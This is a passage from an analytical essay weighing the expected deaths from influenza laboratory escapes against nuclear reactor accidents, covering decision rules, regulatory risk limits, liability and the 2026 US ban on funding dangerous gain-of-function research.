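
False beliefs may also contribute to dread. *Do More Informed Citizens Make Better Climate Policy Decisions?* (Lokshin, Torre and colleagues, 2024) analysed a survey in 37 countries that asked how many people had died in several disasters. Among those who gave a figure, almost 17% thought that Chernobyl had killed at least a million people, and 15% thought the same of Fukushima. Almost 70% underestimated the death toll at Bhopal. Lokshin and colleagues count any answer well above 4,000 for Chernobyl as too high. This is unfair to anyone who had seen IARC's projection of 16,000, but even Fairlie's figure of 40,000 is far below a million.

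When researchers ask people directly about small and large accidents, they usually do not find catastrophe aversion. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) lists 19 results from surveys and experiments. Thirteen show the opposite, with people preferring the gamble or giving priority to small accidents. Three show catastrophe aversion, and three are mixed.

In one of these studies, researchers asked 222 people about deaths on the London Underground. 67% thought that 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in one accident, while 20% thought the single accident was worse. In another, Slovic and colleagues asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce accidents that kill one person or accidents that kill 300. More than 70% chose to reduce the accidents that kill one person.

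In one of the exceptions, *Equity and Public Risk*, Hammerton and colleagues asked 118 people whether society should accept one certain death in a group of 100 or expose all 100 to an independent 1-in-100 risk. A hundred chose the certain death, which rules out several people dying. But when other researchers repeated the question, 42 of 53 people chose the shared risk. Another study found catastrophe aversion in questions about nuclear accidents, but a similar study about road accidents found the opposite. People may therefore be reacting to nuclear power more than to the number of deaths.

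People's answers also depend on wording. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When they described the outcomes as deaths, 78% preferred a one-third chance that nobody would die to 400 certain deaths. When they described the same options as lives saved, 72% preferred the certain option.

Rheinberger and Treich acknowledge that all these choices are hypothetical and that most involve fewer than 1,000 lives. The only study on their list with more than 100,000 deaths also found no catastrophe aversion, but people may be unable to feel the difference between 100,000 deaths and 10 million. Yeo, in *Eliciting and Assessing our Moral Risk Preferences*, asked a more careful question, about what people thought was morally required. One choice was between saving 45 of 50 stranded people for certain and a 90% chance of saving all 50. The least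 popular view was that one must take the safer option. But about half of the subjects failed an attention check, so the result is provisional.

Fairness can also favour the gamble, as when the thousand certain deaths fall on miners and the 1-in-10,000 risk falls on everyone equally. The decision theorist Ralph Keeney showed in 1980 that when people's risks are independent, sharing a risk more equally makes it more likely that many people die together. An official who wants both fairness and fewer catastrophes therefore has to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

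Catastrophe aversion would make laboratories look worse beside reactors, but the effect is much smaller than the differences between published estimates of laboratory risk. A pandemic that kills 20 million people is 1,250 times as deadly as Chernobyl on IARC's projection. With γ = 1.2, each pandemic death would count about four times as much as each Chernobyl death. With γ = 0.84, which Rheinberger estimated from choices about road accidents, each pandemic death would count about a third as much, though that estimate is a weak guide to events that kill millions.

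### Unknown odds

The government in the example knows the chance is 1 in 10,000, but nobody knows the corresponding chance for a laboratory. Many people treat known and unknown odds differently.

The economist Daniel Ellsberg gave the classic demonstration in 1961. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on drawing red than black. But most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", because they know that exactly 60 balls would win. No single probability for black fits both choices, because the first makes sense only if black has less than a one-in-three chance, and the second only if it has more.

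This preference for known odds is called ambiguity aversion. Suppose experts can say only that the yearly chance of 10 million deaths is between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. Expected deaths are then between 10 and 10,000 a year. Stefánsson describes a rule for such cases, maxmin expected utility, under which an official judges each option by its worst plausible average. The official would compare 10,000 expected deaths with 1,000 certain deaths and choose the 1,000. A milder version uses a weighted average of the best and worst figures. An official who gave the worst figure a weight of just 10% would still choose the certain deaths.

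Someone who thinks the two extreme probabilities are equally likely should average them, which gives a probability of about 1 in 2,000 and roughly 5,000 expected deaths. So uncertainty about the odds is no reason to abandon expected deaths unless the official cannot form even a rough opinion about which estimates are more credible. Officials also cannot justify ambiguity aversion by appealing to public preferences. Rheinberger and Treich report that in experiments with losses and unlikely events, people more often prefer unknown odds to known ones.

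Judging each activity by its worst published estimate would make laboratories look far more dangerous, with 1.6 million expected deaths per facility-year compared with about two for reactors. It would also let anyone change the comparison by publishing a higher estimate, however weak the reasoning behind it.

### The precautionary principle

Many laws and treaties deal with unknown odds through some version of the precautionary principle. Under the version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a UN statement on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. A government following this principle couldn't ignore the 10 million possible deaths merely because experts disagreed about the odds, but the principle wouldn't settle which activity to permit.

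A stronger version of the precautionary principle forbids any action that might cause serious harm. Sunstein objects that every course of action, including doing nothing, might cause serious harm. Selgelid applies this objection to laboratories in *Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), an ethical analysis for the US government's review of that research. The research could start a pandemic, but it might also help to control a natural one, so the strong principle forbids both doing the research and refraining from it.

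Maximin, a stricter rule than maxmin expected utility, avoids this contradiction by comparing only the worst possible outcomes and ignoring their probabilities. Selgelid illustrates it with invented numbers. Without research on bird flu, there is a 10% chance that a natural pandemic kills 100 million people, or 10 million expected deaths. With the research, better countermeasures might reduce the toll, but there is also a 1.1% chance that an accident or an attack starts a pandemic, which in the worst case kills 2.5 billion. Expected deaths with the research total 9.66 million across all outcomes. The research therefore lowers expected deaths, but maximin rules it out because its worst case is deadlier.

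Selgelid finds it reasonable to worry about the 2.5 billion deaths but thinks maximin goes too far. It would rule out research with enormous benefits if the worst possible outcome were slightly worse than the alternative's, even if that outcome were extremely unlikely. Under maximin, the government would have to choose the thousand certain deaths even if the chance of 10 million deaths were one in a trillion.

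Sunstein proposes the more limited principle that governments should avoid catastrophic dangers once they are sufficiently likely. This is more workable, but someone has to decide how likely and how catastrophic a danger must be, and those choices largely determine which dangers governments should avoid.

In a 2014 paper, Nassim Taleb and colleagues apply the precautionary principle only to the danger of ruin, meaning irreversible harm that can spread through the whole world. They argue that repeated exposure to even a small chance of ruin eventually makes it likely, and that no later benefit can make up for it. A yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 becomes about 1% over a century and 63% over 10,000 years. They accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for harm that stays local, in which they include nuclear power on a limited scale. Cirillo and Taleb later argued that the principle should guide policy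 wherever a risk is both extreme and able to spread through the whole system, and that officials should not compare pandemic deaths with deaths from car accidents or falls from ladders.

This version distinguishes laboratories from reactors more sharply than the others do. A laboratory that might start a worldwide pandemic would need to show that it could not cause ruin, while a reactor would need to show only that its benefits exceeded its costs. However, 10 million deaths are about 0.1% of humanity, so the principle applies to the government's choice only if the disaster could grow much larger. People can also disagree about what could cause ruin. Taleb and colleagues included genetically modified crops, which many scientists consider no more dangerous than ordinary ones. Natural pandemics can also spread worldwide, so Sunstein's objection applies again if the research would make them less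 likely.

### The dismal theorem

In the government's choice, expected deaths are finite because every disaster kills exactly 10 million people. Suppose instead that 10 million is the minimum toll and that larger tolls follow a Pareto tail with α = 0.6. Expected deaths then rise from 1,000 a year to about 7,700 if a pandemic can kill at most 800 million people, and to about 21,000 if the limit is 8 billion. Without a limit, expected deaths would be infinite.

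In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman argued that something similar can happen even when the loss itself has a limit. The result, which Weitzman derived for climate change, is known as the dismal theorem. It works in four steps:

1. Economists usually assume that an extra dollar is worth more to people who have less. In one common version, every tenfold fall in consumption makes an extra dollar 100 times as valuable, without any limit.
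2. Nobody knows how widely the possible outcomes of climate change are spread, and there are too few data to settle it. Averaging over the possible spreads produces a fat tail, even if each one separately has a thin tail.
3. In a fat tail, deeper losses become rarer too slowly. Suppose that a fall in consumption to a hundredth of its present level is an eighth as likely as a fall to a tenth. An extra dollar would be worth 100 times as much after the deeper fall, so that outcome contributes 12.5 times as much to the average. Still deeper losses contribute even more.
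4. The expected value of a dollar passed on to the future is therefore infinite, and a cost-benefit analysis would recommend giving up almost everything today to provide it.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in 2011 that the theorem holds only with a sufficiently fat tail and a formula in which the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society with such values would spend almost any amount to remove even the tiniest chance of losing everything, for example to an asteroid, and no society does. Rheinberger and Treich note that much of the later debate has concerned this formula. Stefánsson cites a simpler objection from the philosopher John Broome, that no catastrophe can be infinitely bad because humans are "a finite species living on a finite planet".

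Nordhaus and Broome are probably right that the infinite average is an artifact of the mathematics. But Weitzman's worry still applies, because the average depends on where the analyst sets the limit, as it does for epidemics.

This difficulty affects laboratories much more than reactors. Corral proposes comparing the chances of exceeding a given death toll instead. Cirillo and Taleb recommend a related approach, citing Dutch engineers who design dykes for the highest sea levels instead of the average. The ranking of laboratories and reactors then depends on the toll chosen. A reactor has roughly a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of an accident with more than 1,000 deaths, which is 7 to 50 times higher than Gryphon's figures imply for a laboratory. For more than a million deaths, the laboratory is more dangerous on almost any estimate, because a reactor accident that large is barely conceivable.

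### Pascal's mugging

One standard defence of using averages is that actual results approach them in the long run. Selgelid gives the example of a bet on a die that pays $7 for a six and costs $1 for anything else. It gains 33 cents a roll on average, so someone who can play all day should take it, but someone who can play only once has a five-in-six chance of losing. A 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of disaster is much more like the single roll, because a government would have to last tens of thousands of years before its actual losses were likely to be close to the average.

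Pascal's mugging takes the problem to an extreme. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, invented the thought experiment in 2007, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later turned it into a dialogue. In a version with deaths, a stranger demands your wallet and threatens to use magical powers to kill a million trillion people if you refuse. If you think there is a one in a quadrillion chance that the threat is real, refusing comes to 1,000 expected deaths, as many as in the government's choice. If that doesn't persuade you to hand over the wallet, the stranger can always name a larger number.

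If only people now alive count, there is a limit to how far a larger threatened death toll can make up for a low probability. At most about 8 billion people can die, so a threat needs a probability of at least 1 in 8 million to reach 1,000 expected deaths. A lone stranger's claim to have magical powers is much less likely than that to be true.

Another response is to ignore all probabilities below some cut-off, which regulators call treating a risk as *de minimis*. This saves time, and people do something similar every day, but it causes problems when small risks add up. Stefánsson describes a regulator who approves many chemicals one by one because each has a trivial risk, although together they are dangerous. Over time, people who use such cut-offs can take more risk than they would knowingly accept.

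Laboratories and reactors would have the same problem, because a cut-off favours whichever activity the analyst divides into smaller pieces. With a cut-off of 1 in 100,000 a year, an official could ignore one influenza laboratory at Gryphon's lower estimate of 1 in 500,000, but not all 14 together, whose combined chance is about 1 in 36,000. The official could also ignore a large release from one reactor with a calculated chance of 1 in a million a year, but not from 415 such reactors, whose combined chance is about 1 in 2,400. The unit of time matters too, since a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year is about 1% a century.

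Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price, a philosopher, was criticising commentators who dismissed warnings about AI, but presents the rule as general. If an accident with 16,000 deaths deserves attention at a probability of 1 in 100,000 a year, then a pandemic with 20 million deaths deserves the same attention at 1 in 125 million. Every estimate of the risk from influenza laboratories except Fouchier's is far above that threshold.

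Price's rule also shifts the burden of proof to people who want to dismiss a catastrophic risk. They should first estimate how likely they are to be wrong. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA managers cited a disaster risk of 1 in 100,000, while the agency's engineers put it at about 1 in 100. For technology that might threaten the whole species, Price suggests the safety of commercial flights, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very rough upper limit on acceptable risk. That figure is hard to apply to a laboratory because it covers a flight of a few hours, while laboratory risk is measured per year.

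Price accepts that Pascal's mugging is a reasonable objection, but replies that people should rely on the expertise of whoever raises the alarm. The objection also does not apply when the claimed probabilities are far from tiny, as they would be for laboratories if the chance of a pandemic is 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 500,000 a year.

It can be hard to rely on experts who have a stake in the answer. Johnson describes how CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, assessed whether its Large Hadron Collider could create a dangerous black hole. All five members of its safety group worked in CERN's own theory division, and CERN changed its main safety argument after a leading physicist questioned the old one. The collider has since run for years without harm, but the episode supports Price's view that confident reassurances need as much scrutiny as alarming claims.

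Price's rule is better for deciding what to investigate than what to permit. Under it, the government should take the 10 million possible deaths seriously, but the rule doesn't settle whether they are worse than a thousand certain deaths.

### People who would never be born

Counting deaths leaves out people who don't yet exist. In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He supposed that most people would see the greater difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the second would prevent all future lives.

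Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, tried to put a monetary value on preventing human extinction in 2100. As Rheinberger and Treich summarise it, he multiplied a population of 12 billion by $28 million per life to get $336 quadrillion. He chose a value per life more than three times what US environmental regulators used, to reflect the horror of extinction. Even so, he counted only the people alive in 2100, and other writers consider the result much too low.

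Future people make no difference to the government's choice if the disaster always stops at 10 million deaths. But if one in 10,000 such disasters would grow until it killed everyone, the yearly chance of extinction would be 1 in 100 million. If 100 billion more people would otherwise have lived, the expected loss of future lives would be 1,000 a year, equal to the deaths already counted. With 10 trillion future people, it would be 100,000 a year, and the original 1,000 deaths would barely affect the total.

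Both inputs in this calculation are guesses. The two groups in the Persuasion Tournament differed a hundredfold on the chance of extinction, and estimates of the future population differ by much more. The calculation is also open to Pascal's mugging again, because deaths are no longer capped at 8 billion and a large enough future population can outweigh almost any tiny probability.

Some philosophers also object on moral grounds, holding that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone, and that a person who never exists loses nothing. On that view, extinction is terrible because of the people it kills, and the generations that never exist add little or nothing to the harm. But most people think it would be wrong to leave behind an uninhabitable planet even if nobody now alive would suffer from it, which lends the opposing view some support.

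Giving weight to future generations makes laboratories look worse compared with reactors, potentially by more than any other change to the rule. The figure for reactors would barely change, because no reactor accident could kill everyone. The figure for laboratories would rise only for work with pathogens that could conceivably end humanity or cause a permanent collapse, which excludes nearly all high-containment research. If a natural pandemic could do the same, giving weight to future generations would also favour any research that made such a pandemic less likely.

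## Benefits, legal limits and who pays

A government can compare two activities by their expected deaths alone if they are equally useful. But reactors and influenza laboratories are useful in different ways, and people accept the danger of either only because of what it produces. A fair comparison should therefore subtract the deaths each activity prevents from the deaths it is expected to cause.

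### The deaths a reactor prevents

If a reactor closes, another source has to supply its electricity. In 2007 Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in *The Lancet* that European coal power causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour (a billion kilowatt-hours) and gas about three, nearly all from air pollution. An average reactor generates about 6.4 terawatt-hours a year. At those rates, generating the same amount from coal would cause about 160 deaths a year, and from gas about 18.

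Nuclear power accidents account for about one death per reactor-year, including projected cancers. Mining and normal operation add about half a death, by Markandya and Wilkinson's figures. An accident ten times as deadly as Chernobyl would raise the accident figure to about nine, and nuclear power would still be safer than gas. In 2013 Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths by replacing fossil fuels.

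Newer coal plants with good filters have lower death rates than these averages. A reactor that replaces a wind farm saves hardly any lives, because wind and solar power cause about as few deaths as nuclear power.

### What the influenza experiments are for

Defenders of the disputed influenza research claim two main practical benefits from knowing which genetic changes help a virus spread between mammals. Health agencies, which collect influenza viruses from birds and other animals, could spot dangerous ones sooner. The knowledge could also help show which animal strains should get priority for vaccines, since nobody can prepare a vaccine against all of them. Fouchier adds the longer-term aim of predicting and preventing pandemics.

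Lipsitch and Inglesby reply that these experiments should be compared with the alternatives, not with doing nothing. A funder with a fixed budget could spend the same money on safer virology, surveillance or new treatments. If a grant for the disputed work would save 1,000 lives and the same grant for vaccine development would save 900, the net benefit of the disputed work is 100 lives, and only that benefit should be weighed against the risk of a pandemic.

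Lipsitch and Inglesby also doubt that the practical benefits are large. The effect of a mutation depends on the rest of the virus's genes, so a list of worrying mutations can mislead. One mutation that experiments had linked to greater danger appeared in some samples of the 2009 pandemic virus but did not make the virus more severe or more contagious. Nobody had ever identified a pandemic strain before its pandemic began. Some governments were already stockpiling H5N1 bird flu vaccines before the experiments, and Lipsitch and Inglesby saw no sign that the results changed those preparations.

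The experiments proved that a few mutations could let H5N1 spread between ferrets, which safer work could not have proved. Lipsitch and Inglesby accept this but note that it leaves open whether such a virus would spread between people. Basic research often has unexpected benefits, which supporters can also cite, but that is true of the research a funder would support instead, so it is no reason to prefer the riskier kind.

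Natural respiratory epidemics kill an average of 2.5 million people a year in the simulations by Madhav and colleagues. A laboratory with 2,000 expected deaths a year, the low estimate from Lipsitch and Inglesby, would have to reduce that toll by roughly 0.08% to prevent as many deaths as it is expected to cause. At their high estimate, 1.6 million in the published correction, it would have to prevent nearly two-thirds of those deaths. The 0.08% would have to come on top of whatever safer research would have achieved. Nobody has shown that it does, although the target sounds modest, especially as knowledge can remain useful long after an experiment ends.

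### The returns to science as a whole

Clancy estimates that the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. The estimate includes the long-run effects on incomes and health.

Clancy then uses the model to ask whether faster science is still desirable if it also brings engineered pandemics closer. The model assumes that new technology will eventually cause a sudden jump in the yearly risk of a biological catastrophe, which begins what Clancy calls a "time of perils". Faster science makes both its benefits and this period of higher risk arrive sooner.

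If no catastrophe could end civilisation, faster science would be worthwhile as long as its dangers raised the annual death rate by less than about 0.15 percentage points. In a world of 8 billion people, that is 12 million extra deaths a year. The forecasts in the Persuasion Tournament imply a far smaller increase.

The answer is much less clear if civilisation could end. Clancy calculates that the tournament's experts implied a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters did. In one version of the model, faster science is harmful on the experts' figures if the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare, but the future would have to be worth enormously more on the superforecasters' figures. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, though the two groups' accuracy on short-term forecasts gives little basis for choosing between them.

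The model mainly covers bioterrorism, and it estimates the return on the average dollar of research rather than on any particular experiment. A high average return does not justify an unusually dangerous project, and it also strengthens the case for the alternatives to that project.

Clancy quotes an argument that would count against singling out a few experiments. In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann wrote that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can separate them for long. Lipsitch and Inglesby's proposal requires this separation, but only for a very small part of biology. They think it is feasible because almost all other research on dangerous microbes carries little or no risk of starting an epidemic.

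### How much risk regulators tolerate

Regulators of nuclear and chemical sites have had to decide how much danger the benefits justify. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) divides risks into three bands. A yearly chance of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is normally intolerable whatever the benefit of the activity. A risk below 1 in a million per year is "broadly acceptable". Between these levels, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of a further precaution would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

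These limits protect individuals, so they hardly distinguish a danger to ten people from the same danger to ten million. HSE therefore also treats the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The nuclear regulator has a stricter target of 1 in 100,000 a year for accidents at a site that cause 100 or more deaths, including later deaths from cancer, and wants operators to aim for 1 in 10 million.

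The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted its safety goals in 1986. For people living within a mile of a reactor, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk of death from all other accidents, or about 1 in 2 million a year. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the reactor should be no more than 0.1% of their risk of fatal cancer from all other causes, or about 1 in 500,000 a year. The goals guide the commission's decisions but are not legal limits on each plant.

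Some governments draw a limit line on an F–N graph, which plots how often accidents kill *N* people or more. HSE gives only one point, but analysts often extend it into a line with a slope of −1. The table compares that line with Hong Kong's limit for hazardous installations and the guideline the Netherlands used for decades.

| Deaths | Britain, extended at a slope of −1 | Hong Kong, slope of −1 | Netherlands, slope of −2 |
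|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion |

With a slope of −1, an accident ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare, so a site with only one possible accident faces the same limit on expected deaths whatever the accident's size. With a slope of −2, it must be a hundred times as rare, which builds catastrophe aversion into the rule. A Dutch site whose only possible accident kills 1,000 people is therefore allowed only a hundredth of the expected deaths allowed at a site whose only possible accident kills ten.

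Limit lines can give perverse results, as Andrew Evans and Neville Verlander argued in 1997. Take the British line, on which the limit is 0.01/*N*. A site with a 1-in-50,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people breaks the limit, although it has only 0.02 expected deaths a year. A site that follows the line exactly from one death to 1,000 passes, with

0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000) ≈ 0.075

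expected deaths a year, nearly four times as many.

### Nuclear and chemical limits in a laboratory

No country appears to set a numerical limit on the chance that a pathogen escapes from a laboratory. Regulators instead prescribe precautions for each level of containment. HSE inspects both high-containment laboratories and chemical plants, and its rules for laboratories specify equipment and procedures.

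The nuclear and chemical limits can still be converted into limits for a laboratory. Suppose a pandemic would kill 20 million people in a world of 7 billion, the world population Lipsitch and Inglesby use in their calculation. That is one person in 350, so each person's yearly risk is the yearly chance of a pandemic divided by 350. To keep everyone's risk below 1 in 2 million, the yearly chance of a pandemic would have to be below 350 in 2 million, or about 1 in 5,700.

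| Rule | Highest yearly chance of a pandemic |
|---|---|
| British limit for a member of the public | 1 in 29 |
| British threshold for a "broadly acceptable" risk | 1 in 2,900 |
| British criterion for 50 or more deaths | 1 in 5,000 |
| US safety goal for prompt deaths | 1 in 5,700 |
| British nuclear target for 100 or more deaths | 1 in 100,000 |
| British criterion, extended at a slope of −1 | 1 in 2 billion |
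| Dutch guideline, slope of −2 | 1 in 400 quadrillion |

Hong Kong would not allow such a laboratory, because its risk limits prohibit any facility where an accident could kill more than 1,000 people, however unlikely that accident is.

Limits on individual risk are far too weak for laboratories that could start a pandemic. A laboratory that only just met the US goal would be expected to cause 3,500 deaths a year. Regulators wrote these limits for sites that endanger their neighbours, but a pandemic endangers all 7 billion people, so a tiny risk to each adds up to many deaths.

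The extended lines are hard to take literally because regulators drew them for accidents with up to about a thousand deaths. Extending them to 20 million deaths makes the result depend almost entirely on the slope. The British nuclear target is probably the most useful benchmark, since it covers any accident with at least 100 deaths and doesn't need to be extended. At the select-agent infection rate of 0.2% a year, a laboratory would meet this target if fewer than one in 200 infected workers started a pandemic.

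Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate, 1 in 10,000 a year, meets the US goal but is ten times the British nuclear target. Gryphon's lower estimate of 1 in 500,000 meets the British target, and its upper estimate of 1 in 75,000 slightly exceeds it. Only Fouchier's estimate of 1 in 33 billion meets the extended British line, and it still exceeds the Dutch guideline by a factor of 12 million.

The world's reactors would also have missed the British nuclear target, since accidents with projected death tolls above 1,000 have happened about ten times as often as the target allows. However, British inspectors apply the target to the calculated risk of a particular site, and no British site has a reactor of Chernobyl's type.

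### Who pays for a nuclear accident

Legal limits are meant to prevent accidents. Liability rules determine who pays for the damage, and they can also prevent some accidents, because an operator who expects to pay has a reason to be careful.

Under the US Price–Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of each large nuclear power station must buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress would decide whether to provide more. In return for this limit, operators give up most of their legal defences after a serious accident, so victims need not prove negligence.

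The American fund is small compared with the cost of the worst accidents. Japan expects Fukushima to cost about $160 billion. Around a third of that is for dismantling the plant, which the fund doesn't cover, but the remainder is more than six times the fund. Japanese operators have unlimited liability in principle, but they needed only 120 billion yen of cover, about half of 1% of the eventual bill, and the government had to rescue Fukushima's owner.

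Critics call the American cap a hidden subsidy, because the public bears the risk above it. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2008 that the cap was worth only about $600,000 a year to each reactor. That estimate also depends on how likely the largest accidents are.

### Charging for the risk of a pandemic

No comparable fund covers laboratory escapes. In a 2017 article, Sebastian Farquhar, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Andrew Snyder-Beattie proposed adding the expected cost of an accident to the price of risky research. Government experts could estimate the risk and set a charge, or the law could require laboratories to buy liability insurance, and insurers would estimate the risk. Funders would then judge projects as usual, but against their full cost to society. They would not need to quantify the scientific benefits, which Gryphon's study described only in words.

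The next table shows what the charge might be at $6 million per death, the value that Wheatley and colleagues used for nuclear accidents.

| Estimate | Expected deaths per laboratory-year | Yearly charge |
|---|---|---|
| Fouchier, highest figure | 0.05 | $300,000 |
| Gryphon Scientific | 8 to 1,100 | $48 million to $6.6 billion |
| Klotz, 2019 | 109 to 8,700 | $650 million to $52 billion |
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, corrected | 2,000 to 1.6 million | $12 billion to $9.6 trillion |

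A reactor operator could afford this kind of charge. The charge for one expected death a year would be $6 million, and a reactor's electricity sells for hundreds of millions of dollars a year. A laboratory could afford it only if Fouchier's estimate were roughly right. Under any of the other estimates, the charge would far exceed an ordinary research grant and would in practice stop the work, unless the funder thought the results were worth tens of millions of dollars a year.

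The main objection to insuring laboratories against causing a pandemic is that no insurer could cover the risk. Insurers do best with many independent losses of limited size and known frequency, such as house fires. A pandemic has none of these features. At $6 million per death, one that killed 20 million people would cost $120 trillion, about a year of the world's economic output. An insurer would have to cap the policy, and the premium would then reflect the cap instead of the full expected harm. With a cap of $1 billion and a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of such a pandemic, the expected payout is $100,000 a year, while the expected harm is $12 billion a year.

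An insurer would also pay only if somebody proved that the laboratory was responsible. Given the disputes over the origins of the 1977 influenza and COVID-19, an insurer could reasonably expect to avoid paying for many real escapes, so it would charge less. A laboratory might also become more reluctant to report an infection that could expose it to a claim.

These objections are strong against compulsory insurance but weaker against a charge set by the government. A charge can discourage dangerous work even if it raises far too little to compensate the victims of a pandemic. But officials would have to choose among risk estimates that differ by a factor of 200,000, even without Fouchier's. A charge also does little for fairness if the money stays in the country that hosts the laboratory. Selgelid argues that risky research is less acceptable when the danger falls on people who are unlikely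 to benefit, or when nobody compensates them for the harm.

### The American funding ban

The US government chose a ban instead of a price or a numerical limit. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), released on 28 July 2026, ends federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". It defines this as work that is capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences" and that aims at, achieves or carries a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes. These include making an organism more harmful or more transmissible, helping it to resist vaccines or drugs, changing which species it infects, and recreating an extinct pathogen.

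Research that only might produce such an outcome can still receive funding, but a new federal review body must first confirm that it falls outside the ban. The policy also bars funding for life sciences research in "countries of concern". Institutions that break the rules can lose their current grants and up to five years of future ones. The ban does not cover privately funded work, and extending it to such work would require further legal action. It also does not cover purely computational research unless that research involves a listed foreign entity.

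The policy sets no numerical threshold for risk. An outcome counts if experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. A "significant" consequence could be a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, so the ban can apply to dangers far smaller than a pandemic.

The government describes this as a risk-based approach, in contrast to earlier rules that relied on lists of pathogens. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) also describes a shift towards considering the potential consequences of research. But the definition of banned work does not depend on how likely the organism is to escape. A laboratory with a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of causing a pandemic and one with a 1-in-33-billion chance would face the same ban for the same experiment. This avoids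 the dispute between Fouchier and his critics, but gives laboratories no credit for better containment.

The health department, HHS, says the policy keeps taxpayers' money away from research that could threaten lives and strain health systems, while support for vaccines and treatments continues. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director calls the policy the first explicit ban on such research.

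Microbiologists object mostly to the ban's wording. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) says that the definitions are broad and that the line between banned and reviewable research is ambiguous. It also warns that the ban will weaken the country's defences against infectious disease. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, argues for investing in safer facilities and training instead, in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

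Some supporters of tighter rules are also uneasy. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) quotes Lipsitch as saying the results could range from "too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy is meant to discourage all kinds of infectious disease research.

The concern about breadth has some basis. Huxiu's *Why Are New US Rules on High-Risk Pathogen Research Controversial?* (2026, in Chinese) reports that the government suspended 40 projects in 2025 under an earlier presidential order, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis kills many people, but it spreads slowly and is usually treatable, so it is a poor match for the pandemic scenario behind the high estimates of expected deaths.

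People also disagree about who should make the decisions. Before the policy appeared, Redfield and Moffit (2026) proposed in *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments* moving final approval of risky grants from NIH to an independent commission. A Senate bill would create such a board. The policy's review body is weaker because the funding agencies set it up themselves and it only makes recommendations to them.

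One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance, and another gives them 180. The shorter deadline passed in mid-November. Later that month, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes for its researchers, still described the suspended projects as paused until NIH sets its own requirements.

A separate proposal, NIH's (2026) draft biosafety policy, could eventually make numerical limits more practical. It would require the institutions NIH funds to report every confirmed or potential laboratory-acquired infection, and every incident at BSL-3 or BSL-4. Unlike the current rules, the draft also covers natural pathogens. It would improve the count of infections, but not the measure of laboratory activity that is also needed to calculate an infection rate.
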